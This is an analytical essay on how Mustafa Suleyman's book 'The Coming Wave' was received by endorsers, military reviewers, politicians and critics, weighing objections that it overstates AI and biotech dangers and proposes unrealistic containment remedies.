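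Suleyman's seventh step is a treaty comparable to those on nuclear weapons. Kane had been the United Nations' senior official for disarmament, so few endorsers were better placed to say whether such a treaty could work. Surprisingly, she does not address this in her endorsement and instead praises the history, the prose and the personal story.

Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist who wrote *Destined for War*, goes further than most of the seven by saying that Suleyman proposes "an urgent agenda of actions governments must take now". But none of the seven names any of the ten steps, says which should come first, or reports having changed an opinion. Barak and Rudd recommend the book to leaders and policymakers in general.

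Some of the endorsers also knew Suleyman professionally, so the support came partly from a circle to which he already belonged. His author biography describes him as a senior fellow at the Belfer Center, which O'Sullivan directs, and a board member of *The Economist*, which chose the book as one of its books of the year. Four of the six specialists in politics, foreign policy and law on the website, including Allison and O'Sullivan, are at Harvard.

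Gates recommended the book to heads of state, but that does not show whether it changed anyone's mind. The LessWrong reviewer guessed, without a survey, that it would change the minds of perhaps 2 per cent of readers. People who enjoy a book like this have often made up their minds before they open it.

### The review in *Joint Force Quarterly*

The most substantial response from the American armed forces was a review in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the National Defense University, in January 2025. It was written by Peter Khooshabeh, a cognitive scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, and Robert Underwood, an army colonel who specialises in the ethics and law of armed combat. They begin by quoting Nietzsche, who wrote that it is better to perish than to hate and fear, and twice as good to perish as to make oneself hated and feared. The quotation is an unusual opening for a military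 review, and it sets up their later objection.

The reviewers call Suleyman's diagnosis "spot on". They see containment as a problem of power, because AI and synthetic biology promise to radically expand what individuals and groups can do. They particularly emphasize falling prices, which they argue drive innovation at least as much as scientific breakthroughs do and strengthen all four features that make the wave hard to contain.

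One of their examples links the transistor to the Arab Spring. Transistors made cheap computers possible, cheap computers and the internet made social media possible, and people who organised through social media set off political upheaval in several countries. Nobody who worked on the transistor could have planned for that. They also describe language models that work with chemistry software on drug discovery and materials design, and enzymes developed at the California Institute of Technology that join silicon to carbon far more efficiently than standard industrial methods. Most of these examples are beneficial, but they still support the argument about omni-use, since a system that helps a chemist plan a useful synthesis could help someone else plan a harmful one.

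Khooshabeh and Underwood tell defence readers to consider the policy and security implications of the containment measures (regulation, technical safety, new forms of ownership and accountability). They write that the technologies matter to the military because commanders must anticipate what rivals and smaller adversaries could use on the battlefield. Two of their examples come from Suleyman's account of China. One is Micius, a satellite that uses quantum physics to protect Chinese communications against methods that could in theory break ordinary encryption. The other is a claim that Tsinghua University publishes nearly four and a half times as many articles on AI as the United States. That is hard to believe of a single university, and the figure probably describes China as a whole.

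The reviewers' most original point for soldiers is that the book makes the term "near-peer" seem increasingly outdated, along with the worldview behind it. American planners use the term for a rival whose forces come close to matching their own, which in practice means China or Russia. If almost anyone can eventually use Chinese or American advances, planners who rank threats by the size of the country behind them will overlook small groups with cheap machines.

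The reviewers disagree with Suleyman about the nation-state. As they read him, strengthening it is the best hope of containment, and they find this "short of the mark" and inconsistent with his own theme. If power spreads to everyone, no single state can rationally expect to contain it alone, so containment has to be international. Suleyman writes that the logic of nation-states is "painfully simple and yet utterly inevitable". The reviewers reply that this inevitability is conditional, because states compete when their leaders choose to see the world as a set of sovereign rivals, and leaders could choose détente and cooperation instead. States would have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate in this way, whether to an actual international government or through lesser measures.

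This is a serious objection, but it describes Suleyman's position too narrowly. He asks for treaties as well as stronger states, and would probably say the two depend on each other. When governments agreed to phase out CFCs, each had to make its own manufacturers comply. A country that cannot inspect its own laboratories cannot keep a promise about them. So a strong state is compatible with international containment and may be necessary for it.

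The reviewers have a better case on motive. Suleyman lists competition between governments among the forces that drive the wave, then relies on the same governments to restrain it. If rivalry is as powerful as he says, giving states more technical ability may only make them better competitors. Suleyman does not explain why rivals would stop competing. Khooshabeh and Underwood say that leaders could choose to stop, but they do not explain what would make them do it. The reviewers would also have liked a more hopeful vision from him, concerned less with keeping states sovereign and more with protecting people's rights, avoiding suffering and fostering beauty.

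They recommend that the joint force, meaning the American services working together, "find a spot for the book on its shelf", largely because they think a careful reader will conclude from it that containment must be international. They think Suleyman himself stopped short of that conclusion.

They also give him too much credit on synthetic biology, saying that he has authority on that subject as well as AI because he contributed directly to both as a co-founder of DeepMind. DeepMind was an AI company, so military readers should check what he says about engineered pathogens against the work of biologists.

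A journal recommendation is the opinion of its reviewers, and it has less force than a place on an official reading list, where the head of a service tells officers what to read. There are fewer of these lists than there used to be. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point notes, in a piece on this year's Marine Corps list, that the army's chief of staff has not issued one for several years. Military opinion of the book was also divided, and another American reviewer thought it overly alarmist.

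### Suleyman's own proposals

In *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, the reviewer for the magazine *Diplomatic Courier* saw the book as an attempt to move a debate forward. The reviewer describes public debates as passing through stages, and says AI had reached the second, "ignorant public debate". At the last stage, a well-informed majority agrees on what should be done. The reviewer adds drily that action need not follow, and expects the agreement to consist of bullet points or memoranda.

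Suleyman tried to shape that agreement directly. In 2023 he was arguing in Washington for government licences, and that summer he and Ian Bremmer published the *Foreign Affairs* essay that Niall Ferguson discussed in his Bloomberg column. MFDF (2026), a review of the paperback for directors of American mutual funds, picks out the passage in which Suleyman asks what a "World Bank for biotech or a UN for AI" would look like. The book mostly leaves that question open, but the essay answers it by proposing a "technoprudential" regime.

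The word "technoprudential" adapts a term from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators often discussed "macroprudential" rules, which protect the financial system as a whole. An inspector who examines banks one at a time may miss a dangerous risk that they are all taking, because each bank can look healthy by itself. A technoprudential regime would look for similar dangers in AI that no test of a single product would reveal, such as many companies and governments cutting back on safety because each fears falling behind.

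The clearest later citation of Suleyman in a think-tank paper concerns this proposal. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution at Stanford published *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper by Ferguson, who had called the book dazzling in 2023. Ferguson (2026) argues that companies and superpowers are running two barely controlled AI races, and that Washington and Beijing need arms control. He says governments have paid "little heed" to Suleyman's 2023 argument that the world urgently needs a technoprudential regime like those for climate change and financial instability, and he links to the essay, not the book.

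As evidence, Ferguson notes that the American government's centre for AI standards has a budget of only $10 million, which he says is less than a senior researcher can earn at a leading laboratory. He also quotes the White House's March 2026 instruction to Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. He concedes that Britain has a safety institute and the European Union has a law, but doubts the law can have much effect when Europe has only one real AI company.

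Ferguson admired the book and took the essay seriously, so he had no reason to play down Suleyman's influence. But his remark covers only the international regime, and other measures on Suleyman's list could have fared better.

MFDF reports that in the paperback Suleyman counts the White House executive order, the British safety institute and the EU's AI Act as positive steps, while saying that much work remains. The book is unlikely to have helped bring about the AI Act. An Irish minister told his country's senate in November 2023 that the final negotiations on the Act had begun that June, three months before the book appeared. The Bletchley summit took place eight weeks after publication, and governments usually need longer than that to conceive, plan and host such a gathering. The book may have helped some officials explain policies that their governments had already begun.

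### Parliaments and speeches

On 22 November 2023, the minister, Dara Calleary, replied to a motion on AI in the Seanad, the upper house of the Irish parliament. The debate would have been a natural place to use the book if it had quickly become a standard reference for politicians. The book had been out for eleven weeks, Calleary had just returned from Bletchley, and the senators were discussing how to control a powerful new technology.

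Seanad Éireann's *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023), the official record, shows that none of the senators who spoke before Calleary's reply mentioned Suleyman. Malcolm Byrne, who moved the motion, cited faked audio and video in the recent elections in Slovakia and Argentina, and predicted that somebody would fake an Irish party leader days before a vote. Others raised a cyberattack on the Irish health service, employers' use of software to watch their staff, and an estimate that Google's AI could one day use as much electricity as Ireland. None of them mentioned engineered viruses, Suleyman's gravest example.

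Even so, some of their proposals resemble his. Byrne wanted someone independent to check, before any AI system went into use, that companies had managed the risks, which is close to Suleyman's step on audits. The motion called for a Committee of the Future like Finland's and for technology training for members of parliament. Both fit Suleyman's demand that governments learn to understand what they regulate. The senators had reached these ideas from their experience of social media, elections and product safety law, so a later policy's resemblance to one of the ten steps is, on its own, weak evidence that it came from the book.

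One speech also suggests why a legislator might avoid quoting Suleyman. Gerard Craughwell complained that parliaments were calling in Elon Musk to tell them where AI was heading. He wanted Ireland to rely on its own experts instead of "major multinationals with a vested interest" in steering governments their way. Trade reviewers had counted Suleyman's position in the industry in his favour, but a politician who shares Craughwell's view would see it as a reason to look elsewhere, especially after Suleyman joined Microsoft four months after the speech.

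Politicians do quote insiders, so distrust of them can't be the whole explanation. On 15 June 2026 Andrew Hastie, the Australian opposition's spokesman on industry and sovereign capability, gave a speech in Sydney about AI and national independence, *Tom Hughes Oration 2026* (Hastie, 2026). He took his account of the economic dangers from *AI Superpowers*, by Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google in China. His account of the two AI races came from a recent article by Ferguson, and his moral framework from Pope Leo XIV's letter on AI. If these parts of the speech draw on Suleyman at all, they do so only indirectly, through Ferguson.

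Yet Hastie starts from a worry that runs through *The Coming Wave*, that companies are outgrowing states. He compares the roughly $3.3 billion the American government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with the more than $109 billion private investors put into AI the year before. He wants Australia to build its own AI, a very different answer from containment.

Hastie argues from nuclear weapons, one of Suleyman's few examples of a dangerous technology that governments have managed to hold back. He sees that success as a loss for Australia. A secret government paper of March 1968 advised that Australia had the skills to make material for a bomb, and warned that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would end work on weapon design. The prime minister, John Gorton, did not fully trust the United States to defend Australia in a nuclear crisis. In 1969 he won his cabinet's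 approval for a reactor at Jervis Bay that would have kept open the option of building a bomb. He signed the treaty reluctantly in 1970, and his successor cancelled the reactor. Australia has depended on American protection ever since, and Hastie says it must not make "the same mistake with AI".

The story partly supports Suleyman, because a capable government with serious doubts about the treaty signed it and never built the bomb. But Australia gave up the weapon under the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and Hastie sees no such guarantee for AI. Two days before he spoke, the US government had ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to cut off all foreigners from its two newest models, and he had lost access. Khooshabeh and Underwood hope that states will give up some sovereignty to contain AI together. Hastie drew the opposite lesson from losing access overnight.

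## The objection that the book overstates the danger

Most of the politicians and officers who recommended *The Coming Wave* accepted that the danger was about as great as Suleyman said. Scott Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, found parts of the book terrifying but doubted that the danger was as large or as close as Suleyman claimed. In a *Guardian* review on 8 September 2023, three days after publication, he wrote that AI research had stalled before and that law and custom already held back the worst uses of new technology. He added that climate change was doing damage now, while the catastrophes in the book were unlikely by Suleyman's own account.

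Suleyman and Bhaskar anticipate objections like these in the first chapter, where they predict critics will say that the alarm is overblown, that change is incremental, that AI is in another hype cycle, and that societies cope with crises rather well. They respond there mostly by accusing the critics of pessimism aversion. That does not answer the objections, though other passages in the book answer some of them.

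### Whether AI will stall again

Shapiro first notes that AI has gone through "winters", long periods when early promise faded and funding dried up. He concludes that another winter is a real possibility, and that it would give societies more time to adapt to the technology and perhaps to hold some of it back.

A blogger's chapter-by-chapter *Notes About The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* quotes Suleyman admitting that AI has often felt like "a distant promise" since the term appeared in 1955. He thinks the breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that Geoffrey Hinton built with two students. This explains why he believes the AI winters are over, but it doesn't rule out another. None had set in by late 2026, though a reader in 2023 couldn't have known that.

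He could have made the stronger reply that an AI winter stops new progress but leaves existing tools in people's hands, and that part of his case does not depend on AI. The professor who said that one person could probably kill a billion people was talking about DNA synthesisers, before the COVID-19 pandemic and well before ChatGPT. If the professor was right, an AI winter would not reduce that danger. But if making a pathogen is still too hard for one person, Shapiro's point matters a great deal, because better AI might make it easier.

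Suleyman and Shapiro also disagree about which mistake would be worse. At the book's launch, Suleyman told Axios that he saw no "real harm at this stage" of AI development, but that he would rather regulate too early and slow some innovation than regulate too late. If a winter did come, early rules would have prevented some useful products. Regulating too late could do much more harm, but only if the danger is as large as Suleyman thinks.

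The reviewer for the Society of Professional Economists calls accelerating technological change a cliché, says its speed is impossible to measure, and asks where the personal flying machines and robot plumbers are. The book has no tables or charts, and the reviewer complains of "countless unsubstantiated assertions", such as the claim that the coming wave is the greatest economic prize in history.

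The complaint about evidence is fair, because a claim of exponential progress needs data over time to support it. But it is too strong to say that nobody can measure the speed, since anyone can look up how the price of reading or writing DNA has changed. Measuring how fast technology as a whole is changing society is much harder. The economist's objection therefore weakens Suleyman's larger statements about a historic turning point more than his claim that particular dangerous tools are getting cheaper.

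The same reviewer expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and doesn't see it "sweeping all before it". The reviewer also notes that Suleyman predicts mass layoffs on one page and says ten pages later that companies offering cheap services usually have to invest heavily in people. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment, because a hospital or a bank needs years to reorganise its work around a new tool. It is a weaker reason to doubt the danger from crime, because a criminal needs only one tool that works.

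The Goodreads reader Peter makes the most historical version of the objection. He argues that people experience technological change as waves, but that the underlying development is more or less constant. His example is weaving. The flying shuttle was a small improvement, but it was the last piece inventors needed to run looms on mechanical power. The power loom then let one weaver tend two and a half looms and destroyed the trade of weaving at home. Peter concludes that today's anxiety doesn't show that development has sped up, and adds that productivity growth has been persistently low.

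He cites no sources, but his distinction is useful, since people who feel that everything is changing at once may be noticing the effects of decades of work. His example also supports Suleyman's argument, because if gradual improvements can suddenly wipe out a trade, slow development doesn't protect the people it eventually reaches.

The blog post *AI-pilling for Fun and Profit* objects to an earlier step in the argument. It says the book goes wrong when Suleyman asks whether someone could distil human intelligence into an algorithm, and never really recovers. Suleyman's answer to doubts of this kind, which the economist also quotes, is that for now it matters only what a system can do, not whether it understands anything. This is a good answer about misuse, since extortion software can harm people without understanding the ransom note, but a weaker one about the future, because the way a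 system works may limit what it can ever do.

### Law, custom and the crossbow

Shapiro's second argument is that ordinary legal and cultural resistance will probably slow the spread of the most disturbing practices. In 2018 a Chinese scientist revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. He drew worldwide condemnation and went to prison for three years, and Shapiro knew of no similar reports since. The European Union was also preparing to ban some uses of AI, such as facial recognition in public spaces.

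Suleyman raises this objection himself in the published extract, where he imagines a critic arguing that governments have already brought cars, planes and medicines under control. He replies in the book that scores of states and private groups will race ahead whatever the rules are.

The gene-editing case gives Shapiro only limited support. The scientist announced what he had done, and he was punished after the girls were born. The threat of prison and disgrace deters most scientists, companies and civil servants because they want to protect their careers and reputations. It does much less to deter someone who plans to release a virus and doesn't expect to live a normal life afterwards. So Shapiro has a good answer to fears about designer babies and facial recognition, but a poor one to the mass killing that Suleyman fears most.

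Andrew Gregory makes a broader case for rules in *The Coming Wave book review*, published in *HackSpace*, a British magazine for people who build their own electronics. He receives so many technology press releases that he distrusts claims that anything is just around the corner. He points out that governments regulate guns, cars, chemical weapons and electrical wiring, all of which would otherwise do far more harm. He thinks history shows that regulation is imperfect and frustratingly slow but often effective in the end.

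One of Gregory's examples is the crossbow, which Suleyman also lists among the technologies that people tried and failed to resist. Both can be right, because Suleyman asks whether a technology spread, while Gregory asks how much harm it did afterwards. Gregory's measure is better for most purposes, and it makes the historical record look much less bleak.

But Gregory's measure suits technologies that do harm gradually. Each car crash kills a few people, and regulators can learn from it before they write the next rule, so slow and imperfect regulation works well. It would work badly against a contagious disease designed to kill, because the first failure could be catastrophic. The question is then whether the coming wave includes weapons of that kind.

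Gregory also accuses Suleyman of changing the meaning of "containment", from removing a technology completely at the start of the book to something close to regulation at the end. The first chapter doesn't quite support this, because Suleyman defines containment there as "controlling, curbing, or even stopping" the wave. But this wide definition creates a different problem for him, because governments control and curb cars. If that counts as containment, the history of failure he describes is much less complete than the title "Containment Is Not Possible" implies.

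Walden Bello, a retired professor who co-chairs the board of a research institute in Bangkok, objects to the idea that technology follows its own course. In *AI Techno-Determinism and Techno-Pessimism*, published in Foreign Policy In Focus, he calls the book "quite compelling" and agrees that the technology's effects will be immense. But he thinks Suleyman sees technology as shaping society without being shaped by it. His main example is Suleyman's account of the stirrup. In Bello's summary of that account, the stirrup made mounted soldiers so effective that it created European feudalism.

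The passage quoted in the blogger's notes is milder than Bello's summary. Suleyman writes that new technologies "help create" new centres of power and can reinforce existing hierarchies as well as upset them. He also writes in the first chapter that technology fails because of the institutions around it, yet he says in the same chapter that spreading is technology's "inherent nature". The two claims in that chapter don't fit together well. If the spread of AI depends on institutions, then different laws could change it, and his forecast is really about what governments will do.

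Bello thinks Suleyman misses the real driver, the profit that large companies expect from AI. He believes controls on profit would make the technology far easier to contain. That may be true of commercial AI, but his argument leaves out rivalry between states, which Suleyman also emphasises. The Soviet Union had abolished private capital and still raced to build nuclear weapons.

### Captain Worley's review and the missing biology

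Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, in a review for Air University Press, the publisher attached to the air force's university, argues that Suleyman overstates the threat of AI and synthetic biology while proposing containment measures that Suleyman himself admits are unrealistic. Worley still credits him with solid research and a good starting point for discussion. The views are Worley's own and not the Defense Department's.

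Worley grants that the worst cases are plausible, including surveillance states and companies as powerful as the old East India Company. But he complains that Suleyman spends too long on them and neglects the chance that societies will adapt gradually, which could lead to a quite different outcome. He found the main points so repetitive that they seemed desperate. He also thinks Suleyman undermines his own appeal by trying to rally people to contain technology and then telling them that containment has nearly always failed.

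The criticism about gradual adaptation is the strongest of these. Suleyman anticipates the objection that change will be incremental, but in the first chapter he only explains why people believe this, without rebutting it. The criticism that his measures are unrealistic does not show that he overstates the danger, because a threat is worse if nobody can stop it.

In February 2024, Worley also asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether it agreed with the book, and it replied that it could not give a definite yes or no. He took this as a small example of containment, since Google had put guardrails on what the chatbot would say. He thought the book was unlikely to attract many readers outside technology circles, but it was a bestseller in Britain and the United States.

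Other reviewers share his criticism of the biology. Worley says the book lacks detailed discussion of the subject. Brian Clegg, who reviewed it for Popular Science Books, thinks it has plenty of biology but that Suleyman makes expansive claims without the authority he has on AI. Gregory found the biology vague and "like an afterthought". The paperback's contents page gives some support to all three, with 28 pages for the main chapter on AI and 13 for the main chapter on biology.

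Clegg's criticism is useful because the book had persuaded him about AI. He was alarmed by Suleyman's proposed test for AI systems, which a program passes if it is told to make a million dollars on Amazon within a few months and does so. He found the biology much less convincing.

The weakness matters because Suleyman's largest death toll comes from biology. Shapiro reports his scenario of an engineered virus that spreads less easily than chickenpox, kills about half the people it infects, and could cause more than a billion deaths within months. At that fatality rate, a billion deaths would require infecting two billion people, about a quarter of the world's population.

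Natural diseases that are so deadly seldom spread so widely. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, uses computer simulations of rare and severe outbreaks to estimate average yearly deaths. It estimates 2.5 million from respiratory pandemics, such as those caused by influenza and new coronaviruses, and 26,000 from Ebola and similar fevers. The fevers are deadlier to the people they infect, but they kill far fewer people overall because they spread less. Suleyman's scenario requires somebody to build a virus that combines the deadliness of the fevers with the spread of the respiratory diseases.

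Virologists would have to judge whether one person could do this. At the seminar Suleyman describes, some people raised technical doubts, saying that such diseases would surely be difficult to create and that someone could lock down the databases and secure the hardware. Suleyman presents these doubts as squirming and doesn't answer them in that chapter. They may be wrong, but an expert could check them, and the doubters' embarrassment isn't evidence either way. Kevin Esvelt, one of the two biologists who endorsed the book, does take seriously the idea of catastrophes that anyone could cause, though.

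### Small chances of enormous losses

Third, Shapiro points out that Suleyman himself admits his catastrophes are "tail risks", meaning extreme, improbable outcomes, while climate change was already happening and July 2023 had been the hottest month on record. Shapiro concludes that the defining challenge of the era is to contain carbon, and that Suleyman's costly proposals are a poor answer to dangers that will probably never arrive.

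Suleyman replies that even a slim chance of such outcomes "requires urgent attention". The reasoning behind this is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. For example, a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a billion people would give an expected toll of ten million deaths. The actual toll would be either a billion or zero, but the expected toll is useful for comparing precautions. If laboratory inspections cut the chance from 1 per cent to half a per cent, they would save five million lives on average, more than a programme certain to save one million.

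People routinely take precautions against unlikely disasters. Most homeowners never have a serious fire, but they buy insurance anyway. Governments prepare for pandemics even though most years pass without one. So Shapiro can't dismiss the catastrophes Suleyman describes just because they are improbable.

How much these disasters matter depends on how likely they are, and in the first chapter Suleyman says only that the likelihood of each may be small. The estimate by Madhav and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Spread over ten years, the 1 per cent chance comes to an average of one million deaths a year, less than half their figure for respiratory pandemics. At 2.5 per cent the two would be equal, and at 10 per cent the engineered disaster would deserve four times as much concern. Someone who thinks Suleyman exaggerates may simply have a lower probability in mind, and a reader can't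 tell from "small" which of them is right.

The argument is persuasive when the probability has some basis, such as past outbreaks or a known way of making the weapon, and when a fairly cheap measure would reduce it. The case for inspecting laboratories meets both conditions if the professor at the seminar was even roughly right about DNA synthesisers.

An argument from expected deaths proves too much when it relies only on the size of the disaster. A one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people die has an expected toll of 8,000, and a one-in-a-billion chance has an expected toll of eight. No one can reliably tell two such chances apart, yet the expected tolls differ a thousandfold. Anyone who also counts the people who would have been born later can make the toll as large as they like. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger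 persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money.

The same reasoning can justify the remedies that Suleyman fears. If constant surveillance of everyone removed the whole 1 per cent risk, it would save ten million lives on average, and the calculation would favour it unless the harm of living in a surveillance state were also counted. Banning the technology also carries a tail risk if Suleyman is right that stagnant societies tend to collapse. To choose between the options by expected toll, he would need the probability of catastrophe under each. His argument justifies attention and moderate precautions, but it can't by itself justify drastic ones.

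Tail risks don't automatically put AI ahead of climate change either, because climate change has them too. Luke Kemp (2023), who studies global catastrophes, writes about climate tail risks and tipping points, and says many ecological threats seem worse the more researchers learn. Climate change is therefore already causing damage and also carries a small chance of something far worse. This supports Shapiro's ranking of the two dangers, but it does not make engineered pandemics any less likely, and governments can work on more than one problem.

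The climate comparison also shows that "pessimism aversion" can't explain all disagreement with Suleyman. Shapiro thinks the world faces an emergency, and Gregory ends his review by betting that climate change will wipe out humanity. Both men are willing to accept bleak conclusions, so Suleyman needs another explanation for why they doubt his.

Gregory takes comfort that people at any time in the past 500 years would have recognised the fear of new technology, and that societies have always adapted. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because if humans had failed to adapt and died out, nobody would be here to notice. It is better evidence about smaller disasters, which people would have survived and recorded.

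Shapiro's last objection is partly a joke. He asks why AI can't solve the containment problem too, if Suleyman expects it to help with climate change. If Suleyman's forecasts are right, Shapiro writes, we can ignore his proposals, wait a few years and ask a later version of ChatGPT what to do. But criminals could also get better tools in those years, and someone might release a virus before AI can give that advice. Good advice may not be enough, either. Governments have known for decades that they should cut emissions, but have found it hard because cutting is expensive and their rivals might not follow. Advice from a chatbot would not change that. Shapiro's objection therefore weakens Suleyman's optimism about the climate more than his alarm about containment.

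## The objection that the remedies do not match the alarm

Even frightened readers share the complaint behind Shapiro's joke about asking ChatGPT what to do. They accept Suleyman's explanation of why nobody can contain the coming wave, but struggle to believe his proposal to contain it. Gregory, the *HackSpace* reviewer, writes that the solution is the containment Suleyman dismissed at the start, "only this time we'll do it with our fingers crossed". Worley, the air force captain, calls most or all of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost, though he admires Suleyman for recommending them anyway.

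The book's proportions add to this impression. In the paperback by Suleyman and Bhaskar, about 220 of the 282 pages between the start of the first chapter and the afterword come before "Containment Must Be Possible". The ten steps take up 42 pages, or roughly four each, which is very little for a step such as a treaty between rival superpowers.

Suleyman does not claim to have a finished plan. In the first chapter he demands "watertight answers" about how to contain the wave, admits that nobody has them, and hopes that his book "hints at how". Worley notes that Suleyman later presents the steps as a starting point for further conversation. These disclaimers are honest, but readers who agree that the answers must be watertight have no reason to be satisfied with hints.

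Suleyman could have narrowed this gap by saying how much containment would be enough. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) writes that if people cannot eliminate technology's unintended effects, they might still curtail them. The ten steps could plausibly do that. But he bases his alarm on the damage a single engineered pandemic could do, so a plan that stopped most attempts to cause one would make the world safer but still fail by his own standard.

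### An Apollo programme for a "wicked problem"

Mitcham, a philosopher of technology, and Fuchs published the fullest criticism of the remedies in *Issues in Science and Technology* in summer 2024. They respect the warning, comparing Suleyman to the people who created the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they feared the weapons they had helped to make. They also credit him with opposing the libertarian, anti-state ideas of his Silicon Valley peers. But they find the book "ultimately unsatisfying", mainly because many of its proposals seem to them "deeply naive and unrealistic".

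Their main example is Suleyman's first step, a call for an Apollo programme on AI safety and biosafety. They answer with the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between "the moon and the ghetto", meaning between putting a man on the Moon and raising people out of poverty. Apollo was daunting, they write, but an international AI safety programme would be "a wicked problem of the highest order" even if it were funded.

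"Wicked" here is a technical term, which the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber popularized in 1973 for social problems that people cannot agree how to define, that are never solved to everyone's satisfaction, and that change with each attempt to solve them. By contrast, NASA's engineers knew what a successful Moon landing would look like, and their attempts did not change the problem. AI safety has no agreed endpoint, because governments disagree about what a safe system should refuse to do, new models bring new faults, and criminals study the safeguards to get around them.

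The objection does not apply to everything Suleyman wants to fund. Building a DNA synthesiser that will not print known pathogens is an engineering task with a fairly clear test, and money would help. He also seems to have meant Apollo mainly as a measure of scale. Even then the comparison is awkward, because a safety programme would need similar funding without the motive behind Apollo. Congress paid for Apollo largely to beat the Soviet Union, and Suleyman counts rivalry between states among the forces that make the wave so hard to contain.

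When the book came out, Suleyman told Axios that keeping human control of AI would take the same kind of long-range master plan as the Cold War, when "containment" meant the American policy of limiting the Soviet Union. That comparison suits a wicked problem much better than a Moon landing does, because successive presidents pursued containment for about four decades with no end date. But the treaty Suleyman wants needs China's consent, whereas the United States and its allies could contain the Soviet Union without its consent.

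Mitcham and Fuchs also ask who is supposed to carry out the programme. Suleyman repeatedly writes about what "we" need to do, and they find five possible meanings for the word: Suleyman and Bhaskar, AI researchers and entrepreneurs, scientists and engineers in general, the global West, and all humanity. Suleyman himself acknowledges that the grand "we" is "at present meaningless". His ninth step, popular movements, is meant to build one.

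Suleyman's programme is somewhat circular, since it needs a "we" to carry it out and must also create that "we". It is not hopeless, since the campaign against landmines began with a handful of charities and led in 1997 to a treaty that most countries have joined. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and an AI treaty with the same gaps would omit the two countries that lead the field.

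The reviewers concede that not all of the proposals are "so crazy", and they see efforts by the European Parliament and the US Congress to regulate AI as moves towards the sixth and seventh steps. But they doubt that either the European Union or the United States could be a model for a global commonwealth, and they ask whether any conceivable country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI projects.

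They then ask whether Suleyman is showing the pessimism aversion that he warns others about. The question has some basis. In the first chapter he says that people must follow the chain of reasoning to its end "without fear of where that might lead". His own reasoning leads him to conclude that containment does not look possible, but he turns back "for all our sakes". Still, he spends 220 pages on bleak conclusions, so he is hardly avoiding them. Also, whether Suleyman or his critics make the accusation, it explains why someone might hope without showing that the hope is mistaken.

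Mitcham and Fuchs are least patient with the epilogue, where Suleyman imagines technology that makes people happier and healthier on terms they have chosen democratically. They say this sounds like the "bland cliché that ChatGPT would write".

### John Naughton's review and what the publishers took from it

John Naughton, who reviewed the book for the *Observer*, was kinder but had a similar doubt. Book Marks quotes him calling Suleyman's solution "effectively a utopian dream". He thinks Suleyman knows this and detects an "anguished undertone" in the final chapters. But he credits Suleyman for holding to his position, and says that all of the ten-step plan "makes sense and is eloquently articulated".

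Someone can consistently find each step sensible and the whole plan utopian. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others, and containment needed all ten, the chance of success would be only about 11 per cent. But Suleyman also calls the steps a "nested set of constraints", which suggests that each would stop some of the dangerous projects that got past the one before. If each step stopped just 30 per cent of the projects that reached it, fewer than 3 per cent would get past all ten.

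Both sums use invented numbers, and the second is too optimistic, because a criminal clever enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next. They still show how much the result depends on whether one missing step makes the others fail. Inspectors can audit an AI company without a mass movement, but limits on chip exports may backfire without a treaty, as Ferguson feared. Suleyman says in the tenth step that the measures should reinforce each other. He would have answered Naughton better by identifying the few measures that the others depend on.

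The publishers' quotations from Naughton include none of his doubt. Penguin Random House, which credits the review to the *Guardian*, then the *Observer*'s sister paper, quotes him calling the book "heartfelt and candid". The words "Eloquently articulated" follow an ellipsis. They describe the ten-step plan in the review, but on the publisher's page they seem to describe Suleyman's exploration of the future. The page also includes Naughton's remark about Gramsci. The book's website, The Coming Wave, leaves out that remark and keeps the rest.

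The British paperback credits the *Observer* and has slightly different wording. The book explores what the future "might hold for us all", where the American version has "may hold for us".

The cut matters because several of the endorsements around it praise the remedies. On the website, Harari says Suleyman "offers practical solutions", and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, calls the book "a practical and optimistic road map". All publishers trim reviews, and Naughton did admire the book, but a buyer who read only that page would not learn that he thought its solution was a dream.

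### Shapiro's questions about particular proposals

Shapiro also found the proposals "unfortunately not reassuring", and in his *Guardian* review he asked how some of them would work. For example, he asked why companies would spend 20 per cent of their research budgets on safety, as Suleyman proposes. A company that did so while its rivals spent nothing would probably launch its products later, and Suleyman himself lists profit among the forces that nobody can easily resist.

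A law could require every company to spend the same share on safety, which would remove the disadvantage, at least within one country. But officials would have to decide what counts as safety work. Making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could meet much of the target by relabelling what it already does. A rule about results, such as passing an outside test before release, would be harder to evade.

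Shapiro also asks how a ban on AI in political advertising would survive the First Amendment, under which American courts protect political speech especially strongly. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down limits on what candidates could spend on their campaigns but upheld rules that made them disclose where their money came from. A complete ban on AI would also stop a candidate from using it to translate a leaflet into Spanish. Shapiro is probably right to doubt the ban, though a law requiring labels, or one aimed only at faked recordings of real opponents, would have a better chance. The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so an AI company could choose to refuse political work.

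The hardest question for Suleyman is how anyone would enforce a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. The convention still has no inspectors of its own. Nuclear treaties work better partly because inspectors can count and weigh uranium. Inspectors might also be able to count the advanced chips that train the largest AI models, since these are physical objects from few suppliers, so Suleyman's treaty would be easiest to enforce against the biggest AI companies. It would be hardest to enforce against the lone killer he fears most, because inspectors would have far more trouble finding a DNA synthesiser in a garage.

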